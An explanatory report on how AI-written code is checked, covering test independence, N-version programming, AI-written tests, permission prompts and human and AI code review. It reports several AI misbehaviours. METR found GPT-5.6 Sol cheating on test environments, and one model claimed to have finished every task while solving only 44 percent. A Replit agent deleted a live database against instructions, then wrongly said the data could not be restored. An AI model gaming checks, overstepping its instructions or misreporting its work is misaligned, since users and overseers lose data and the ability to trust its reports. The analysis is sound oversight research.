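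After the merge, Sumner's team ran 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool and dealt with the findings. *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), an unofficial summary of the project's changes, counts 36 security issues that the developers patched in the week of the merge. It does not establish how many came from the AI-written code. But the project needed separate security work despite running over a million automated comparisons, so a team with an ordinary test suite should expect to need it too.

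Tests also reveal little about how hard the code will be to change later. If an agent copies the same calculation into five places, all five copies can pass their tests, but when the rule changes, a programmer may correct only four. Carlini found that AI-written code often duplicated existing functions, and he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. METR's maintainers rejected working code partly for reasons like this, since they and their colleagues would have to maintain it.

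In the Bun project, Sumner tried to keep the code maintainable by having the agents closely imitate the old version. His team already understood the Zig code, so it could find its way around the Rust translation. Carlini's agents had no earlier version to imitate. He judged their code reasonable but far below what an expert would write, and by the end nearly every addition risked breaking something else.

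### Comparing failures with human-written code

A list of failures in AI-written software can't show that AI causes more failures unless it is compared with failures in human-written software. In METR's study, the maintainers also rejected a third of the human-written changes, and without that comparison the agents would have looked much worse. Version 1.4.1 of Bun fixed 202 issues two weeks after the AI-written port was released, but the notes attribute only about a dozen of them to version 1.4.0, and many of the others may have been there for years. Before the port's release, Sumner had counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the port fixed.

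These 128 fixes do not prove that agents write more reliable code than people either. Rust's automatic release of memory would have prevented some of the old bugs no matter who did the translation, and the team corrected others separately. To isolate the effect of AI, engineers would have had to port the same program by hand, with the same tests and three months of further checks. Nobody did this, and nobody is likely to, because Sumner estimates that it would take three engineers a year.

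Companies that investigate their own failures have a similar problem. Suppose AI wrote 75 percent of a company's code changes in a year, and those changes caused six of its ten serious outages. The AI-written changes then caused outages at half the rate of the human-written ones. But ten outages are too few to show that the AI-written changes were safer. If both kinds were equally risky, six or fewer of the ten outages would still come from AI-written code about 22 percent of the time. The company's programmers may also have kept the most dangerous changes for themselves, which would make their own work look worse. A fair comparison needs many more failures, and changes of similar size and difficulty on both sides.

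## When the AI system writes its own tests

People wrote Bun's tests before the port began, so the agents' mistakes could not affect the tests. When an agent builds a new feature, it often writes the tests too. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add the online shop's discount and gives it only the "over 100" poster as instructions. The agent writes code that charges full price for an order of exactly 100, and a test that expects a price of 100. The test passes, although the marketing manager meant the discount to apply to orders of 100 or more.

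A check is independent of the work if an error in the work does not make a matching error in the check more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that code is wrong in 10 percent of cases. If an independent test misses 10 percent of those errors, 1 percent of cases end with an undetected error. If the test repeats the author's misreadings and therefore misses 60 percent of the errors, the share rises to 6 percent.

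More tests from the same source add little. A test could miss 60 percent of errors if 56 percent came from misreadings that the test repeats and it missed a tenth of the rest. A second test with the same misreadings would lower undetected errors only from 6 to about 5.6 percent of cases, while one independent of both the code and the first test would lower them to 0.6 percent.

### Programs that failed together

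N-version programming runs several separately written programs and decides each output by vote. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million. Some engineers also proposed N-version programming as an inexpensive form of differential testing.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program, from the same specification, that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

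Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. If failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is

1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁,

where *P*₀ is the probability that none fails and *P*₁ the probability that exactly one does. With the programs' actual failure rates, this formula predicts about 126 joint failures in a million tests. The researchers counted 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed at once.

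About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line and forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the students' mathematics rather than on the specification. Programs from different universities also failed together, so a shared teacher cannot explain the result.

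Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the students in the experiment had followed no prescribed method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that more disciplined experiments had produced hardly any identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that none of the critics' own experiments had tested for independence. Counting identical faults does not test it, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson's programs also had lower failure rates than any the critics had published, and a NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had also rejected independence. In 2005, Cai, Lyu (one of the critics) and Vouk still called the matter debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability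 Features of N-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that the versions did not fail independently on this one problem, and their programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Redundancy still helped, as voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate from about 700 in a million to about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million.

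In their reply, they also extended the argument to tests, writing that if programmers are likely to make a certain error, the people who prepare the test data are likely to make it too. They cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common fault, which appeared across several agents and all three languages, was calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest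 circle that contains them.

Voting among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the failures came from one very poor program, which any two better ones could outvote. When two of the three programs shared the circle fault, voting did not remove it.

### Tests that confirm what the code does

Coding agents increasingly include tests with their work. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests from five agents in popular open-source projects. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31 percent in January 2025 to 52 percent in July. Much of this rise came from OpenAI's Codex, which entered the data in May and soon produced most of the pull requests. Without it, the July figure would have been about 38 percent. The study did not measure the quality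 of the tests. For most agents, projects merged pull requests with and without tests at similar rates.

The quality of a test written by an AI system depends largely on where its expected answer comes from. If the model derives that answer from the code, the test confirms only what the code already does, like a regression test recorded from an old version. A test derived from the specification can fail the first time it runs if the code doesn't do what the specification requires.

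In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had eleven AI models write tests for 318 methods, which are small named units of code, from open-source Java projects. Each method had a known bug and a later correction, and the researchers ran every test on both versions. A test exposes the bug if it fails on the faulty version and passes on the corrected one. A test with the opposite results requires the bug to pass.

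When the models saw the faulty code, more of their tests passed only if the bug was present (3.8 percent) than exposed it (3.0 percent). When they saw the corrected code instead, 0.5 percent required the bug and 8.5 percent exposed it. A team looking for a bug doesn't have the corrected code, so the researchers had a model read the faulty code, describe what the method was meant to do, and then write tests from this description without seeing the code.

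| What the model saw when writing tests | Tests that exposed the bug | Tests that required the bug | Methods whose bug at least one test exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.0% | 3.8% | 45 of 318 |
| Faulty code and description | 3.2% | 3.8% | 52 of 318 |
| Neither | 2.5% | 1.6% | 55 of 318 |
| Description only | 4.5% | 2.7% | 73 of 318 |

The percentages of tests are low partly because most tests of a faulty method check something it does correctly, so the last column is more informative. The models exposed bugs in more methods when they saw only the method's name and the code around it than when they could read the faulty code. Giving them a description along with the faulty code helped only slightly. Even the best of these approaches missed more than three-quarters of the bugs.

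Better models may not solve this. In the same study, the models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests when shown corrected code also tended, when shown faulty code, to write the most tests that pass only if the bug is present. The models date from 2025, so the exact rates may have changed.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) examines faults made by AI models. Five models wrote more than 230,000 short programs, of which 73,785 were faulty. The researchers set aside the 59 percent of faults that were easy to find and kept 6,066 of the hardest. They distinguish triggering a fault, which takes an input that makes the program go wrong, from detecting it, which also takes an expected answer that shows the result is wrong. In the shop example, any test with an order of 100 triggers the fault, but only a test that expects a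 price of 90 detects it.

AI-written test suites triggered about a third of these hard faults but detected only 1 to 2 percent. The models often found an input that triggered a fault, then accepted the wrong answer as correct. When a model worked out the expected answer from the task description, without seeing the code, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. The study left out easy faults, so these detection rates don't apply to errors in general. It also tested mostly small, inexpensive models.

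A team cannot rely on code coverage to tell whether tests that a model wrote from buggy code will detect bugs. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) finds that coverage is a moderate guide to how many bugs a suite will detect when models wrote the tests from correct code, but a poor guide when the code was buggy.

AI-written tests can be much better when the model has better information. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model received a description of each bug and its fix, and its tests caught 20 of 29 real bugs in Python projects. The projects' existing human-written tests caught 5. The comparison favored the model, because people had written their tests without knowing about the bugs. But it suggests that a model can write a useful regression test once somebody has worked out what the code should do.

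### Passing the test without serving its purpose

A test can also be a poor check even when nobody has misread the task. AI companies train models partly by rewarding code that passes automated tests, which reinforces whatever led to a pass, including shortcuts that defeat the purpose of the test. A careless instruction can also allow such shortcuts. If a programmer tells an agent only to make the shop's tests at 50, 150 and 200 dollars pass, code that gets the price of every other order wrong can still satisfy the instruction.

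In June 2026, METR (2026) found that cheating by a model could make a measurement unreliable. It was estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. METR defined cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task ruled out. It detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup.

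METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considers none of these figures robust. The 95 percent confidence interval for the lowest runs from 5 to 40 hours, and the highest is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. A grader that recorded only whether the model passed would have produced the highest figure.

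We can't infer from this how often the model would cheat on a company's ordinary work, because the wording of the instructions can affect the rate, according to METR. OpenAI also had to approve the publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

An agent's own report that it has finished is even weaker evidence than a passing test. In one set of trials that Jarmak describes, a model submitted work every time but had solved only 44 percent of the tasks, according to an external check.

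### Hidden tests and separate authors

A team can keep some of its tests hidden until the agent has finished, so that the agent cannot tailor its code to them. Tests written by someone else are also less likely to repeat the agent's misreadings of the task. But hidden tests can still check too little. SWE-bench Verified grades code with hidden tests, and maintainers in METR's review would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

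The team also has to trust that the tests stay hidden, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason to doubt that they will. Even an agent that doesn't cheat learns something about the tests each time it finds out whether its latest attempt passed. A team that allows many attempts can reserve a final set of tests and use it only once.

A different AI model could also write the tests. The best evidence on this concerns programs rather than tests. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems, then simulated votes among groups of three programs. When all three came from the same model, voting achieved 27 percent of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44 percent when they came from at least two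 models.

Changing the instructions to the model had almost no effect. This suggests that a team gains little independence by opening a fresh session of the same model and telling it to act as a tester, although the fresh session does not inherit the earlier one's reasoning. Some pairs of models did better, with the best reaching 59 percent. Several of the 12 models were small or already old by 2026, and newer ones may share fewer or more errors. A team that relies on a second model assumes the two will not misread the task in the same way.

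A human tester may be a more independent check on AI-written code than on code written by a colleague. Hamidi and colleagues suspect that AI models make different kinds of mistakes than people do, because the artificial faults that resemble human errors did not match the models' faults well. But their evidence is indirect, and they did not compare human testers with AI ones.

### Mutants, acceptance criteria and proofs

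In mutation-guided test generation, a model writes new tests to detect mutants that the existing suite misses. This is a more demanding goal than coverage, but the result still depends on the current code. In the shop example, the surviving mutant that gives the discount at "100 or more" is the correct program. If the model treats the faulty code as correct, it can detect this mutant with a test that expects an order of 100 to cost 100. That test improves the mutation score but makes the suite reject the correct program.

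Hamidi and colleagues found no clear advantage in choosing tests by their mutation score. These suites triggered 32 percent of the hard faults, compared with 33 percent for suites that ran every line they could and 39 percent for suites that also aimed to try both outcomes of each condition. The suites chosen by mutation score did better on the largest of the four sets of tasks, but the differences were small. The method is better suited to catching errors that later changes introduce into working code, and the team has to trust that the code works now.

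AI-written tests most often lack expected answers from someone who knows what the result should be. A person can supply these by writing acceptance criteria, the conditions that the result must meet, before the work begins. For the shop, one sentence from someone who knows the offer would be enough: "An order of exactly 100 dollars costs 90." The agent can turn that sentence into a test and generate many similar inputs.

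Hamidi and colleagues' results suggest having the AI system write the test inputs and a person supply the right answers. If a person had supplied the right answer for every input that triggered a fault, the test suites could have detected about a third of the hard faults instead of 1 to 2 percent. That is an upper limit, because the person would first have to review many inputs that trigger no fault and would sometimes approve a wrong answer.

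The team still has to trust that the criteria express the purpose and cover the cases that matter. Having a separate author write the code does not help if the criteria are unclear. Ron and colleagues traced some of their agents' failures to an ambiguous passage about angles in the missile specification, even though researchers had revised that document before the 1986 experiment.

It matters much less who wrote a proof when a separate proof checker verifies each step and rejects faulty arguments. An AI model can therefore write both the program and its proof. But the checker doesn't check whether the specification matches what was intended, so a model that also writes the specification can repeat its misreading of the requirements there.

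A specification can also match the offer but be too weak. For example, a program that charges nothing satisfies the rule that no customer pays more than the order total. A person therefore has to read the specification and decide whether it is strong enough. It may be much shorter than the code, but the reader has to understand its formal language. The team also relies on the proof checker, the compiler and the assumptions about the rest of the system.

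## Human review and approval of AI-written code

A programmer can check an agent's work at three points. She can approve a plan before the agent starts, approve each action before the agent takes it, and review the finished change before it is merged into the shared code.

| Check | What she sees | Time it takes | If she says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | One command, such as deleting a folder | Seconds, but many times a session | The agent doesn't run the command and may try another way |
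| Approving a plan | A description of what the agent intends to do | Minutes, often once per task | The agent revises the plan before it writes any code |
| Reviewing the finished change | The changed lines and the test results | Minutes to hours | The code stays out of the shared version, but anything the agent did while working has already happened |

Rejecting a change protects people only if the rejection stops the work. Jarmak contrasts an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the code still runs, with a gate that keeps rejected code from running. If a company asks a colleague for an opinion but lets the author merge the change regardless, its review is only advisory.

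### Approving each action

Claude Code used to ask its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an AI classifier decides instead of the user and blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for the change, reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts.

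That figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully people read the prompts, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a user who judged every prompt perfectly would still approve 99 percent of them. Many users had also chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

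To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that testers had approved. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

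Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Complacency would produce this pattern. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random, so differences between the testers or their sessions may explain part of the drop.

Programmers working on their employer's systems may read more carefully than the testers, who had no project of their own to lose. But the testers may have been more alert than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. The 89 percent figure also doesn't account for false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

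An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, does report false alarms. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

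Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier.

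These figures come from a vendor promoting its own product, and the same article also claims that auto mode users on business plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests. The evidence is still fairly strong that a good classifier beats a person who clicks through dozens of prompts, but much weaker that it beats someone who reads each command carefully. For the careful reader, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression", according to the earlier article, and Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

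### Approving a plan

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans they were asked to approve, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts, which ask them to approve single actions. A plan describes choices the user may have an opinion about, while a permission prompt may show only a technical command whose effects the user has to work out. The difference fits Anthropic's earlier finding that users make most of the planning decisions and leave most of the execution to the agent.

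If the agent for the online shop writes in its plan that it will "reduce the price of orders over 100 dollars", someone who knows the offer can correct this to "100 dollars or more" in a few seconds. She might easily overlook the same error in the code, where it is a missing equals sign. But a correct plan doesn't guarantee correct code, because the agent could still write "greater than" after she has approved "or more".

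The 39 percent rejection rate for plans makes it unlikely that people simply approve whatever an agent shows them, but it doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch. Users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another method, and they may approve a bad one that reads well. Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the permission prompts but reports no similar test with plans.

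### How supervision changes with experience

People who use Claude Code a lot approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts it.

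Anthropic interprets this as a change of method: new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A more sceptical reading is that experienced users mostly check less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that they give the agent more freedom but do not intervene much more often, leaving about 91 percent of turns uninterrupted.

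Users' reasons for interrupting give some support to both readings. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, which requires some attention to what the agent is doing. Another 17 percent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Part of the increase may also come from the change in settings, because users who have turned off the prompts can no longer refuse an action there and have to interrupt instead.

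Less intervention may be reasonable if the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The results are less reassuring for software that other companies build on Claude, where people were involved in some way in 87 percent of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Approving every step is less practical when there are many steps, but complex tasks also give an agent more chances to make mistakes.

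The February study counts interruptions but doesn't measure how many were needed, so it can't show whether experienced users are neglecting oversight or directing their attention better. An experiment could test this by planting errors in their sessions and recording how many they stop. The study also doesn't measure whether users read the finished code, and someone who ignores individual commands may still review the final change thoroughly.

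### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how a mid-sized software company's review of finished changes held up when output per developer doubled. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

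The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. Some of those changes may have needed no comment, but the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

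Pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9 percent more human comments. But by the end of the study, about 90 percent of all pull requests had that label, so most of the code that people no longer reviewed was AI-written.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality had collapsed. They describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 percent. The share of reverts, changes that undo earlier ones, also fell slightly. If reviewers had started approving many obviously broken changes, reverts would probably have become more common.

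A flat revert rate can't show that the code contained no more errors than before, because it counts only errors that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the whole change. The shop might overcharge customers at exactly 100 dollars for months, and a programmer who finally heard of it would probably correct the one line instead. A flat rate can also hide a rise in the number of failures. If a team goes from 1,000 changes a month with 10 reverts to 2,000 with 20, its revert rate is the same, but twice as many failures have reached the shared code.

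Pull requests per developer at the company grew 1.8-fold and reverts 1.4-fold, by He and colleagues' estimates. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but the data do not show whether the bugs were in old code or in new AI-written code. In the 14 days after an AI-written change, developers were not noticeably more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers therefore see evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out a gradual one.

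The company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit its developers' spending on the tools. Results from studies of other projects are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People there reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Among the contributors whose work showed the most automation, the review rate fell below 30 percent, but it had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

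*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84 percent of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in open-source projects had either no recorded review or a review only by AI. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody read is probably lower.

### Why more code leads to few extra releases

Review and other human work may also explain why so much of the additional code has not reached users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits (saved changes to code) and worked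 on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who have to review and release it. If both inputs have equal weight, the output of a stage is

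(½ × *C*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *C* is the amount of code and *H* the human effort, each set to 1 at the start. The equal weights are only an illustration. Doubling the code then raises output by about 21 percent, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent. Doubling both would double it.

The estimates do not show how much of the bottleneck is code review. People also have to decide what to build and when to release it, and a single release may now contain more changes. The study covers mainly public projects and measures quality only indirectly, by how much people use the software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer told MIT Sloan that companies should look at where people spend too much of their time and see how AI can help. For many software teams,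 that would mean using AI to review code as well as to write it.

### AI systems as code reviewers

An AI code reviewer reads a pull request and lists the problems it finds. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested such reviewers on pull requests with known bugs. The best model in February, Claude Opus 4.6, named 47.7 percent of the bugs among its top five findings. By July, Claude Opus 5 named 71.9 percent, at a cost of $2.97. It found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2 percent of those that people discovered only later. The second figure is more useful to a team that already has human reviewers, because it covers bugs that human review missed.

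AI reviewers did much worse in other tests. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave them 584 pull requests, each with one known defect. The strongest reviewer found about a third of the defects, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1 percent. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI reviewers identified about 40 percent of the problems that human reviewers had raised, and they often commented on different aspects of the code than the humans did. The tests use different models, bugs and rules for what counts as a find, so a company can't expect any of these rates from its own AI reviewer. All the tests also leave out bugs that nobody has found yet.

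AI reviewers do best on small changes with familiar kinds of errors. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) scored five models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a reviewer finds most of the problems and raises few false alarms. The score was 0.847 on artificial examples but 0.066 on real pull requests, and it was 15 times as high for small changes as for large ones. Claude Opus 5 also did worse on large industrial projects than on other projects. This is a problem for companies with growing review queues, because large changes take people the longest to read.

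An AI reviewer also needs to know what the code is for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short functions. Claude found all the textbook errors every time, including a wrong rule for leap years. For bugs that could be recognised only with knowledge of the field that was not in the code, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent. One function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points, and in all five attempts Claude complained about something else and declared the calculation correct. The experiment was tiny, but an AI reviewer that had not seen the terms of the offer would face the same problem with the shop's discount rule.

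False alarms are hard to count because the "correct" code used for comparison may itself be faulty. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5-generation models rejected supposedly correct changes 27 times. In 18 of those cases, they identified a real defect that the official fix also contained. Some reported false alarms may therefore be valid warnings about errors that the project's own programmers missed.

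Finding a problem is useful only if someone then fixes it. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), AI systems from different companies reviewed code and revised it in response. Of 40 completed attempts, four passed the hidden tests, and all four had already passed before the review. The study used only 12 programming problems, so it can't show that AI review is useless in general. AI help with review can also create extra work for people. In randomised trials in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviews tended to take longer when reviewers could see more AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised, because they felt responsible for checking those too. Showing the fixes to the code's author but hiding them from reviewers unless they opened them removed the delay.

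*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that teams should stop having people review AI-written code. It claims that people reading changed lines are badly placed to catch an AI system's errors, and that waiting for human review cancels out the time AI saves. Results from He et al. support the second claim. The first is too strong, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. But those maintainers knew their projects well and were paid for the reviews. A hurried reviewer with twice the usual load may catch far less, and in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* human and AI reviewers each found bugs that the other missed. A team could use AI review on every change and keep human reviewers for large changes and for questions about what the software should do.

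### When review fails

Reviewing finished code cannot prevent damage that an agent does while it is working. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which sells online programming tools. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data, which he recovered with Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

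Lemkin had said no in advance, but the agent could still delete the data. If its login had given it access only to a copy, the same command would have deleted only the copy. Other companies have had similar scares. Anthropic's log of incidents in which its agents went too far includes an attempt to change the structure of a live database.

A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it too. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the live data and the means of recovering it, and notes that a warning in the instructions does not reduce what an agent is able to do. An agent that adds a discount to the online shop needs the code and a test database of invented orders, but not access to customers' records, the payment account or the backups.

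Limited permissions can also make approval prompts more useful. In the February study, Anthropic used Claude to classify agents' actions in other companies' software and estimated that only 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a company confines an agent to places where every other action can be undone, the company could require approval only for the irreversible ones, or about one action in 125. A person who sees so few prompts has more time to read each one and less reason to assume the next one is harmless.

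These limits don't protect against errors in code that the agent had permission to write. Once someone merges the faulty discount, the shop overcharges its customers even if the agent never touched the live database. A backup can restore deleted orders, but it can't unsend an email or make leaked customer records private again.

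## Why most other work is harder to verify than code

Automated tests, code review and rollback all belong to programming, and few other kinds of work have anything like them. Errors may therefore escape more often when people delegate other work to AI systems. The argument for this has four steps:

1. People delegate a task when the AI system's output costs little and looks right.
2. In programming, running the finished code exposes many errors.
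3. Nobody can run a legal brief, a forecast or most other work.
4. A larger share of the errors in such work therefore reaches use.

Weak checks might not matter much if AI systems made fewer errors. In Huang and colleagues' notation, the share of delegated tasks that end in an undetected error is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *φ*), where *p* is the AI system's accuracy and *φ* is the share of errors that a check detects. Suppose an AI system gets 90 percent of both programs and briefs right, tests catch 70 percent of the faulty programs, and a reader catches 20 percent of the faulty briefs. Then 3 in 100 programs and 8 in 100 briefs would have an undetected error. If the system got 97 percent of briefs right, only 2.4 in 100 would. The argument therefore depends on how accurate AI systems are outside programming, as well as on how good the checks are.

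### Cheap output that looks right

Feng and Liu report that The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with experiments, runs them and writes them up, produces a paper for less than $15. Monperrus points out that AI can generate a full paper in minutes, while reviewers spend hours on each submission.

The output also tends to look right, and better models may make the remaining errors harder to see. Laban and colleagues found that weaker models damaged documents mostly by deleting content, while the most advanced ones mostly left the content in place but got it wrong. A treasurer would probably notice a ledger that stops in September, but she could easily miss an expense of 200 that has become 800. *WordEval* (2026), a benchmark for editing Word files, also exposes failures that a check of the visible text or a screenshot misses. For example, an agent might make a heading large and bold without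 marking it as a heading, so the table of contents omits it.

But AI-written code is also cheap and usually looks right. These qualities help explain why people delegate work to AI and why they don't check it. If more errors go undetected outside programming, either the checks there must be weaker or the AI systems must be less accurate.

### What running a program reveals

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei describes how much the effort of doing a task can differ from the effort of checking it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but a finished one is quick to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a more extreme example. Finding two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

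Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, are as hard to check as to do, and some are harder to check. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

Software is harder to check than Wei suggests. He puts it among the tasks that are easy to check, and gives the example that engineers needed years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. A layperson who sees the photos load still can't tell whether a stranger can read her private messages. Wei himself notes that following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it.

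Running code is still an unusually good check. Bun's test suite gave the agents a list of failures to work through, and a law firm can't get a similar list from a finished brief. But unless the program crashes, a test needs an expected answer to reveal an error.

### Properties that make work verifiable

Wei is mainly interested in training. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. A company that trains a model on huge numbers of attempts needs all five. Someone who has delegated a single report has less need to run thousands of checks at once, but cares more about whether she can repair the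 damage if the report is wrong. Six properties matter most to her.

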